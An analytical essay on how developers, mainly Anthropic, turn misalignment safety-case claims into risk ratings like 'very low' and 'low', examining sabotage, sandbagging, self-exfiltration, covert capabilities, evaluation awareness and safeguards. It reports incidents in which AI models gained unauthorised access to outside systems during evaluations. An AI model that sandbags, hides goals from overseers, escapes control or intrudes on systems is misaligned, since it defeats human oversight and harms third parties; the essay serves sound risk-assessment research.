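# Turning Safety-Case Claims into Risk Levels: Defining Very Low, Low and Medium Risk and Allowing for Model Uncertainty

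## Risk ratings in frontier-model reports

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any existing system can do. Some developers of frontier models publish risk reports, which assess how much catastrophic risk their models pose, given the models' capabilities, their behaviour and the safeguards around them. "Catastrophic" covers only the most severe harms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing such risks. The assessment ends in a risk rating, a word or short phrase such as "very low" or "low". Most readers will remember the rating and little else, so it matters how the developer derived it from its argument.

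Risk reports are newer than system cards, which developers issue with each new model and which mainly describe what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the third version of its policy. It assesses the company's safeguards as well as its models, includes models that the company runs only internally, and gives an overall rating for each category of risk. Anthropic now repeats or updates the rating for misalignment in its system cards, which has made the two kinds of document less distinct. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals, or in ways, that its developer did not intend.

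A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Somebody has to define "safe enough" before the argument can succeed or fail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk they saw, not claiming to have reached any level fixed in advance. A risk report of this kind keeps the argument of a safety case but has no preset threshold, so the rating matters much more. Without a threshold to check the argument against, the rating is the only summary of how safe the system is, and readers can learn only as much from it as its definition allows.

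### From claims to a rating

A claim is one statement in the argument that must hold for the conclusion to follow. The conclusion itself is the top-level claim. Evidence is whatever supports a claim: a test result, say, or the record of an earlier model in use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes a manageable example. Sabotage here means that an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main worry was that the model might have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", that is, goals that it would pursue consistently across many situations and that could lead it to sabotage. The company made four claims, here in shortened form:

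1. A model trained under Anthropic's current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a battery of simulated scenarios, inspections of the model's internals and reviews of its use, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harmful action very difficult while the safeguards are in place.

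As evidence for the first claim, Anthropic pointed to earlier models, above all Opus 4.5, which many people had used in fairly high-stakes work without any warning signs of such goals. It also had Opus 4.5 score Anthropic's training environments from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to reward power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world, and no environment that it managed to grade scored above 18. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily yield a model with a coherent hidden goal. Models that they had trained to lie about certain matters would usually admit it when pressed. Anthropic acknowledged that this last line of evidence is weaker because most of the experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6.

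The claims depend on one another. A clean alignment assessment (claim 2) is weak evidence if the model could have hidden its goals from the assessors, so claim 2 depends on claim 3. Anthropic wrote that none of the first three claims was sufficient alone, but that together they made the chance of dangerous coherent goals very low. It considered its case weaker against misalignment that appears only in a narrow set of situations, and for that it relied on safeguards, with support from claim 4. Its top-level claim, based on all of these arguments, was that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

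In this example, the top-level claim contains the rating, and the claims below it use similar terms: "relatively unlikely", "very unlikely" and "very difficult". Each term has to be defined before anyone can say exactly how "relatively unlikely" and "very unlikely" combine to give "very low". By August 2026, Anthropic's misalignment argument had grown to eight claims, several with numbered subclaims, so there were more such terms to combine.

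### What a model can do and how much danger remains

Risk ratings are easy to confuse with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer considers stronger safeguards necessary. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds grade how capable a model is in a field such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people who have only basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns the ability to stand in for the scarce experts that novel weapons would require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. This describes what the model can do, whereas a risk rating assesses how much risk it poses in the world with its safeguards in place.

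In its February risk report, Anthropic gave a higher risk rating where the model's capability was weaker. It found that Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, kept the model under its enhanced protections, and rated the risk from non-novel weapons "Very low but not negligible". It judged that the model was not yet capable enough to help well-resourced actors with novel weapons, but rated that risk "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Safeguards probably explain part of the difference, since Anthropic lists several layers of protection against the non-novel threat, while its case on novel weapons rests mainly on the limits of the model. The rest may come from the novel threat itself, which Anthropic called "inherently uncertain" and associated with far more damage than COVID-19 caused.

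Readers can't infer a model's risk rating from the capability thresholds it has crossed. A model can be above a high threshold and still have a low risk rating if its safeguards are good. Developers can also have trouble bounding the risk from a model that is below every threshold.

The two are connected in practice, though. Anthropic's earlier policy required an "affirmative case" on misalignment, in effect a safety case, for any model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Opus 4 had not crossed it, and Anthropic (2025) stated in the pilot report that the exercise was not "load-bearing" under the policy. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it either, but Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than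 the company liked. The report on Opus 4.6 exists partly because of this difficulty, which had led Anthropic to promise a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

### What the policy requires of a risk report

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and made risk reports an ongoing requirement. In version 3.4, effective July 8, Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model whose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It must describe the threat models (specific ways a model might cause harm), the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards, with some discussion of how well they work.

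Anthropic promises to assess the "remaining absolute risk" for each threat model, which it describes as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It also promises to give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Because the rating describes "absolute" risk, a developer cannot get a good one by arguing that its own contribution is small because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis. The company may still use it, but promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal share is limited. If it finds that the industry-wide level of risk is "high" and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must add an analysis of its competitors and an account of its public advocacy. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and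 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

So "high" has procedural consequences under the policy, but Anthropic does not define "very low", "low", "medium" or "high" there. Its industry-wide recommendations aim to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", which it also leaves undefined. No probability or amount of harm separates one rating from the next.

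The policy uses numbers elsewhere. Its threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and a footnote explains that if a year's progress normally amounts to a ninefold scale-up, the doubled rate is about 81-fold. The policy gives no comparable explanation of its risk ratings. Anthropic's policy page describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but this overstates the requirement, which a report can meet with a rating in words.

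Outside reviewers could press for definitions. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important to judging the risk, though the trust can also request one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these documents. Its most recent review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on the internal version of the August report.

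### The misalignment ratings, October 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk several times. In April, after the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The summary of its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the rating by reference to an earlier model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as "posing very low alignment risk". *Claude Opus 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a fuller wording from the same card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept the "low" rating in its September card for Opus 5.5.

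| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Bowman and colleagues, pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic, sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic, alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
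| July 24, 2026 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5, in the wording that thezvi quotes | "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | "low" |
| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | "low" |

In April, Anthropic reported a higher risk but kept its rating at "very low". It said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model to date, but was also significantly more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. It judged that the net effect was a higher risk, which it stated in a subordinate clause.

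It is reasonable for a rating to stay the same when the risk changes within the range it covers, but readers can't tell how large the change was without knowing the ends of that range. Suppose, with invented figures, that "very low" meant any probability below 1 in 1,000. A tenfold rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 would leave the rating unchanged, while a rise from 9 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000 would change it. The ratings therefore don't rule out that the risk changed more in April than in August, even though only the August rating changed. The size of the August change is even harder to judge because Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributed it to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

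The comparisons are less informative than they seem because they rank models by risk without showing how far apart the models are. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, quotes the May rating as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called the risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

The ratings are less clearly ordered than the table suggests, because Anthropic sometimes uses "low" to include "very low" and sometimes as a separate, worse rating. In its February report, Anthropic gave four ratings, three of them "very low" in some form, but summed them up by writing that risks were "low" for each of its priority threat models. Anthropic (2026) used the word in the same broad sense in the summary of the Opus 4.8 system card, writing that catastrophic risks "remain low". But on June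 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. About seven weeks later, the same one-word difference was reported in the news.

A sceptic might say that the ratings only record an impression. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls the marginal assessments under Anthropic's policy "a function of vibes", although he thinks they lead to good decisions most of the time and tentatively accepts "low" for misalignment. His complaint is mostly about capability thresholds, which at least have a written definition to argue over. The policy doesn't define the ratings, so the first thing to settle is what quantity "very low" and "low" describe and how much of it separates them.

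## How one report went from eight claims to "low"

In its August 2026 report, under the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations in its models, counting only the harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over the outcomes. Anthropic gave no figure for it. Instead, it divided the total into parts, made eight claims about them in words such as "unlikely" and "low", and chose its rating in light of those claims.

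The report appeared on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its misalignment argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and considers slightly more capable overall.

Anthropic also used a broader definition of misalignment than in its Opus 4.6 report, which focused on consistently pursued goals. The broader definition, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, applies to a single computation in a single context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave). The computation doesn't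 have to be observable, and honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count.

### Dividing the total into parts

Anthropic first divided the risk by where the misalignment came from and how it would do harm:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that nobody created on purpose and that causes harm through one of eight pathways. In the first two, a model might do safety research half-heartedly (Anthropic calls this sandbagging) or deliberately undermine it. In the next two, it could help future misaligned models through the code it writes or through their training data. It could also copy itself out of Anthropic's control or keep running inside the company without authorisation. The last two pathways involve the research of other AI developers and the decisions of major governments. Uncovered risk also comes from misalignment that nobody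 created on purpose, but the harm happens through a pathway not on this list. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI model created deliberately.

The next step was to divide covered risk by what Anthropic knows about the misalignment and how widely it appears:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

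Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for the developer to miss. The sum excludes unknown misalignment that isn't severe, because by definition it can't contribute to covered risk.

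Finally, Anthropic wrote each of the three parts of covered risk as a product:

risk = probability that this kind of misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × unmitigated fraction

The unmitigated fraction is the share of potential harm that safeguards would not prevent. If they would prevent nine tenths of it, the fraction is one tenth.

These equations are what thezvi calls accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition. He accepts them but doubts they are useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations. An identity provides no evidence, but it does work as a checklist. Once Anthropic has written risk as a sum of products, a reader can check which factors it has argued for.

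### The word for each factor

Anthropic attached a word to almost every factor. Some of the words in the table below are translations. For example, Anthropic's claim that harm is "likely to be mitigated" appears as a low unmitigated fraction.

| Part of the total | Factor | Word | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Probability | High | Anthropic has observed examples |
| | Harm if it occurs | Low | Claim 2 |
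| | Unmitigated fraction | Low | Claim 5 |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Probability | Very low | Claim 3 |
| | Harm if it occurs | None given | None |
| | Unmitigated fraction | Somewhat low | Claim 6 |
| Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Probability and harm together | Low | Claim 4 |
| | Unmitigated fraction | Low | Claim 5 |
| Uncovered risk | Whole term | Low | Claim 7 |
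| Engineered risk | Whole term | Low | Claim 8 |

For known misalignment the probability is close to 1, so only the other two factors can lower the risk much. How much the safeguards lower it depends on what "likely" means. If it means a four-in-five chance of preventing the harm altogether, the unmitigated fraction is one fifth, and the safeguards reduce the risk fivefold. Whether that is enough to move the risk from "low" to "very low" depends on how far apart those two levels are.

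The table's empty cell, where Anthropic gave no rating for the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, matters more. Anthropic presumably regards this as the worst case and relies on its being very unlikely. But a very unlikely outcome can still contribute a lot to expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that known misalignment is certain to exist and safeguards leave a fifth of its harm, while pervasive misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and safeguards leave half of its harm. Both would contribute equally to expected harm if pervasive misalignment would do 400 times as much harm before safeguards. That ratio isn't obviously too high, since "catastrophic" here extends to existential threats. So "very unlikely" is enough to make this part of the risk very low only if somebody has also put a limit on the harm.

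### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic's Claim 1, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is missing from the table because it isn't about any of the factors. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate its behaviour and prevent harm. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly in tests of the skills this would require, such as reasoning out of sight and disguising what they are doing.

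Many of the other claims rely on Claim 1, much as the clean assessment of Opus 4.6 relied on that model being unable to hide its goals. In these claims, a lack of evidence for misalignment counts as evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the tests were to reveal misalignment if it existed. Suppose assessors start with a 10% probability of severe pervasive misalignment, and their tests never raise false alarms (the figures are again invented). A clean result lowers the probability to about 1% if the tests would expose real misalignment nine times in ten, but only to about 9% if the model can hide so well that they would expose it one time in ten.

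Anthropic uses this inference in several places. It argues that earlier models were free of severe pervasive misalignment because it would have noticed otherwise, and it applies the same reasoning in its alignment assessment of the current models. Its view that known misalignment is fairly harmless depends partly on having found no sign that models misbehave covertly, and its case that safeguards would prevent harm depends on misbehaviour coming to light. Claim 1 is therefore a shared premise, and if it fails, the several claims that depend on it fail together. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, and it lists this possibility first among the limitations of its argument.

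The evidence for Claim 1 has a similar weakness. A test of a model's ability to deceive its assessors is informative only if the model isn't deceiving them during the test. thezvi objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise. He still finds some of Anthropic's other evidence reassuring on this point and thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he expects the claim to become less true as models improve.

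### The case for low covered risk

For Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", Anthropic offers four lines of evidence:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The training that the two models actually received is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
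- The results of the alignment assessment make it "unlikely".

None of the four lines of evidence would justify "very unlikely" on its own. Together they might, provided they could not all be wrong for the same reason, but they all rely on Claim 1, which makes that less certain. Anthropic also now finds the second line of evidence less convincing. Its researchers have deliberately produced models that misbehave in a wide range of situations, and the behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic doubted that training without that aim would produce misbehaviour on the same scale, but it became less sure after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

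thezvi agrees with Claim 3 as Anthropic sets it up, since people would probably know about misalignment that was truly pervasive. He objects to part of the fourth line of evidence, where Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it, only partly undermines the assessment. His point is that this may be right on average and wrong in the case that matters. If a model is dangerously misaligned, he thinks, its awareness of the test undermines the result much more. He also worries that developers who know what they are going to measure will end up training for the measurement. Anthropic had Claude write a review of the risk assessment, which it printed in the report, and that review contains the same concern.

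Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic concedes that the examples it has seen are concerning, but it doesn't consider them catastrophic, and it thinks the models were misaligned only in how they tried to do well at the task they were given. It cautions that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that when the report came out it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The rating therefore left out at least one known case, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still listed that review as planned on September 9.

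Anthropic is less confident about Claim 4, which covers unknown context-dependent misalignment. It uses the same arguments as for Claim 3, but each is weaker because rare misbehaviour leaves less evidence. Anthropic also argues that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, since a model would have to get many things right. This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. However, it will stop working at some point as models become more capable, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour with scale as a limitation.

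thezvi finds the case for Claim 4 weak and mostly a matter of "our experience suggests this", although he thinks the claim is probably true. He is more critical of the distinction behind it. The context that triggers the misalignment could be the model's confidence that it isn't in training or in a test. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and thinks it might be more so. If he's right, it is worrying that the less confident of the two claims is the one about this kind.

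Anthropic assesses whether safeguards would prevent harm (Claim 5) separately for different situations. Where the harm arises inside Anthropic and is reversible, its argument has four steps: a model would probably need to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic could observe them, Anthropic would probably notice at least one, and it could then probably prevent the harm. All four steps have to hold, so Anthropic can't be more confident in the conclusion than in the weakest step. It also calls harm from sandbagging and from irreversible threats "likely to be mitigated". For use by customers, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies on its judgement that catastrophic harm is less likely there than from internal use. thezvi isn't convinced on irreversible threats, because he sees no reason to presume that the consequences would be anything other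 than bad if Model 2 did escape.

Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment (Claim 6), and thezvi rejects even this. He argues that unknown pervasive misalignment must already have escaped detection, so the people responsible for preventing the harm were wrong about a great deal and probably would not have prevented it. This is a good argument, because the unmitigated fraction has to be estimated for the case where the misalignment exists, and in that case the developer's tests have already failed. If thezvi is right, the middle and last factors for pervasive misalignment could both be large, which leaves Claim 3 as the only reason to think the product is small.

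### The risk outside the covered pathways

Anthropic gives much shorter arguments for the two remaining parts of the total. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient." Anthropic says it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with the eight pathways. For each pathway, it believes that the harm is unlikely or that it would detect and prevent the harm.

Strong safeguards against eight listed dangers may be weak evidence of safety against an unlisted one. thezvi compares the list to test data in machine learning. If developers had designed their safeguards without thinking of these eight pathways, success against all eight would suggest that the safeguards work against others too. Since they had the pathways in mind, success shows only that they prepared for what they expected. He also thinks that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm and so neglects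 harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing something else. He interprets most of what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack as incidental harm of this kind. In defence of Claim 7, no one can list dangers that no one has thought of, and listing eight specific pathways at least opens them to this sort of criticism. These are reasons to make the list, but they don't show that the uncovered risk is low.

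Claim 8 is that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". Anthropic argues that it would be hard to engineer misalignment that could both do catastrophic harm and escape detection, and that few people would want to, because people generally act in their own interest and a catastrophe would not serve it. thezvi guesses that the claim is true but sees a gap in the argument about motives. Someone might deliberately introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended. This would still meet the definition of engineered risk, because the misalignment was intentional.

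### From "very low" to "low"

A short section titled "Overall assessment of risk" follows the eight claims. In it, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" (quoted by thezvi), but it rated the risk "low" because uncertainty had increased after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that one other threat model, non-novel chemical and biological weapons, also moved up in severity, and that neither went above "low".

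By September, when Anthropic published its assessment, it had found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected to the open internet. As is standard in such evaluations, they were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in released models. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. It found the fourth, which happened in January, after coming across more transcripts in August. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity.

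These incidents don't fit neatly into the formula, because breaking into an outside organisation's systems during a test isn't in itself one of the eight pathways. thezvi points out that Anthropic cites them although its argument doesn't directly deal with cybersecurity. They still bear on the reasoning behind the claims. Anthropic discovered them some time after they happened, by searching old records, so thezvi asks whether the company would notice if its models were misbehaving. This worry differs from Claim 1 because it doesn't assume that the models hid anything. A developer can also miss evidence by not looking in the right place, which makes a lack of evidence less reassuring even if the models have no covert capabilities.

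It was also unclear what the incidents showed about the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The milder interpretation is reasonable, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that it would not knowingly do to a real company. But Anthropic's retreat from that interpretation gives it good reason to be less sure of the argument that depends on it.

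Anthropic kept its argument's conclusion but raised the risk rating to allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is wrong. It could instead have weakened some of the eight claims. A separate adjustment is more transparent in that readers can see what Anthropic would have concluded without it. But they can't see how large the adjustment was, because Anthropic didn't estimate the probability that its reasoning was wrong. thezvi, who criticises much of the argument, supports the adjustment. He writes that even if he accepted all the claims and Claim 8 were "very low", he would still want to rate the overall risk as low.

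### Whether there are two kinds of "low"

He objects to the statement that "very low" was still available. Anthropic had just rated engineered risk as low in Claim 8, and engineered risk is part of the total. Expected harm can't be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. If engineered risk is low rather than very low, the total is at least low, even before allowing for uncertainty.

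The objection doesn't apply to Claims 2 and 4, although they contain the same word. Those claims are about expected harm before safeguards, which Anthropic still has to multiply by the unmitigated fraction. A low harm times a low fraction may well be a very low risk. Claim 8 is about the whole term for engineered risk, so there is nothing left to multiply it by.

There are two ways to defend Anthropic. One is to read "low" in Claim 8 as "low or lower", as Anthropic had used the word in its February summary. Claim 8 would then be consistent with a very low total, but it would not help to establish one. The other is to treat Claim 8 as a statement about scope. As thezvi presents it, Anthropic concludes from the low engineered risk that it can reasonably limit its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally. There would then be no contradiction, because "very low" would describe only the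 part of the risk that Anthropic had analysed, but a reader who took the rating to cover all misalignment risk would be misunderstanding it.

The second defence seems better because it explains why Claim 8 gets so little argument compared with the others. On either reading, the published rating of "low" is consistent with the claims, but Anthropic's explanation of the change is in doubt. If "low" means the same thing in both places and Claim 8 is included in the sum, the claims alone already implied a low risk, and uncertainty after the incidents did not bring it to that level.

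thezvi himself is "inclined to say risk is 'medium'". He says that reading the arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk is low. He had expected stronger ones, and he assumed that Anthropic had published the best it could find. He also writes that catastrophic harm in the near term is "clearly still unlikely", which some people would take as a description of low risk. He knows that the words are loose: as far as he can tell, nobody has strictly defined very low, low or medium, so the conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey".

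The review for METR was closer to Anthropic's rating. In the contents list of his later newsletter, thezvi summarises it as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but they report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks before publication. Without a boundary between "low" and "medium", METR's "low" and thezvi's leaning towards "medium" could reflect the same estimate just as easily as a disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

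## Stating what the rating measures

A developer can't set a boundary between "low" and "medium" risk until it has said what the rating measures. It has to choose the harmful event and decide what counts as causing it. It also has to say which models and what period the rating covers, what baseline scenario it compares against, and whether it is rating probability or expected harm. Each choice can change the rating even if the models stay the same.

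### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and explicitly declines to adopt any statutory definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, does give figures, as do two state laws on the safety of frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Document | Term | Harm to people | Financial harm |
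|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
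| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |

New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's. OpenAI's financial threshold is still at least a hundred times higher than either state's. Suppose a model, with its safeguards in place, has a 1% chance of causing an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people, and a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills or injures thousands. Its chance of causing a "catastrophe" is then 1% under California's definition and 0.1% under OpenAI's.

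The choice also affects which dangers a report covers. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. That argument is plausible if a catastrophe has to threaten global systems, but much weaker if $1 billion in damage is enough. SB 53 also lists cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct it covers.

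There are reasons to use the plain meaning of "catastrophic", as Anthropic does. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, which doesn't suit a model that gradually corrupts safety research, and no death toll quite captures the "destabilization of global systems". But a developer can say roughly how large a catastrophe is without adopting a legal definition. Anthropic's policy does this for novel weapons, referring to events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Officially reported deaths from the pandemic come to about 7 million, more than a hundred thousand times California's figure. Anthropic has no such benchmark for catastrophic risk in general, and it deals with the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. It could therefore honestly give two different answers about how high its catastrophic risk is.

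### Causing a catastrophe or contributing to a later one

In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed the risk of actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Including contributions makes sense because sabotage may do no direct harm. For example, if a model hides a flaw in a safety technique, the harm comes later, if developers rely on the technique to control a more dangerous model.

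To measure a contribution, an assessor needs a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the sabotage. The contribution is the difference between the two cases:

added expected harm = probability of sabotage × (probability of catastrophe with sabotage − probability without it) × harm if the catastrophe happens

Nobody can observe the difference, because only one of the two cases ever happens. In a footnote to its February risk report, Anthropic gives an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large contribution. It explains in a second footnote that an increase of 50% implies about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself.

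This is a proportional increase, so its size depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of committing this kind of sabotage. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, sabotage raises it to 15%, and the model adds 1 in 2,000 to the overall probability. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, the model adds only 1 in 20,000. Two assessors who agree on everything about the model could therefore differ tenfold on how much risk it adds, because one thinks catastrophe is more likely even without sabotage.

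Contributions are also hard to add up. If a catastrophe needs two acts of sabotage, removing either one would prevent it, so each act's contribution is the whole catastrophe and the sum counts it twice. If either act alone would be enough, removing just one changes nothing, so neither seems to contribute. Anthropic's August argument covers eight pathways, and some of them could lead to the same disaster. This is one reason to share thezvi's doubt that anyone can add up the expected harm from individual computations.

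The word "significantly" causes a different problem, because an assessor who looks only for significant contributions would miss small ones that add up. If their effects are additive, a thousand acts that each raise the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point would together raise it by about one point. Half-hearted safety research, the first of the eight pathways, could well do its damage this way. Expected harm is a better measure here because it counts contributions of any size.

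Lawmakers had the same difficulty. SB 53 covers a model that would "materially contribute" to the harm, and New York's legislature wrote "caused or materially enabled", so somebody still has to decide what is material. Anthropic recommends a narrower standard for the whole industry, which is a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. The word "irreversibly" excludes damage that people find and repair in time.

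### Which models and uses, and over what period

Ratings for individual models don't give a company's total risk, because the risks accumulate. Ten models that each pose a 0.05% risk pose about 0.5% together, if the risks are independent. In February, Anthropic gave the rating "very low but not negligible" both in a report on Opus 4.6 alone and in a risk report that it described as an assessment of its "activities as a whole". Both ratings may be right, since one level can cover a range of values, but the second is a stronger claim because it covers more models.

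The same model can also pose very different risks depending on how it is used. In February, Anthropic said it would consider it "very unlikely" that models would contribute seriously to a catastrophe if they can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they do. It would consider this "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and on how closely people monitor them. Anyone giving a rating therefore needs to state which uses they assumed, because the rating can become out of date when customers or employees start trusting the model with more.

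Some reports also exclude certain causes. Anthropic's February threat model included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Its April update on Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and Anthropic excluded honest mistakes again in August. thezvi relays an objection from Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an AI could carelessly launch other agents or train a new model and so create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. Excluding mistakes makes the subject clearer, since incompetence and bad intentions need different remedies. But it means that a low rating for misalignment doesn't cover every way an AI might cause a catastrophe by itself.

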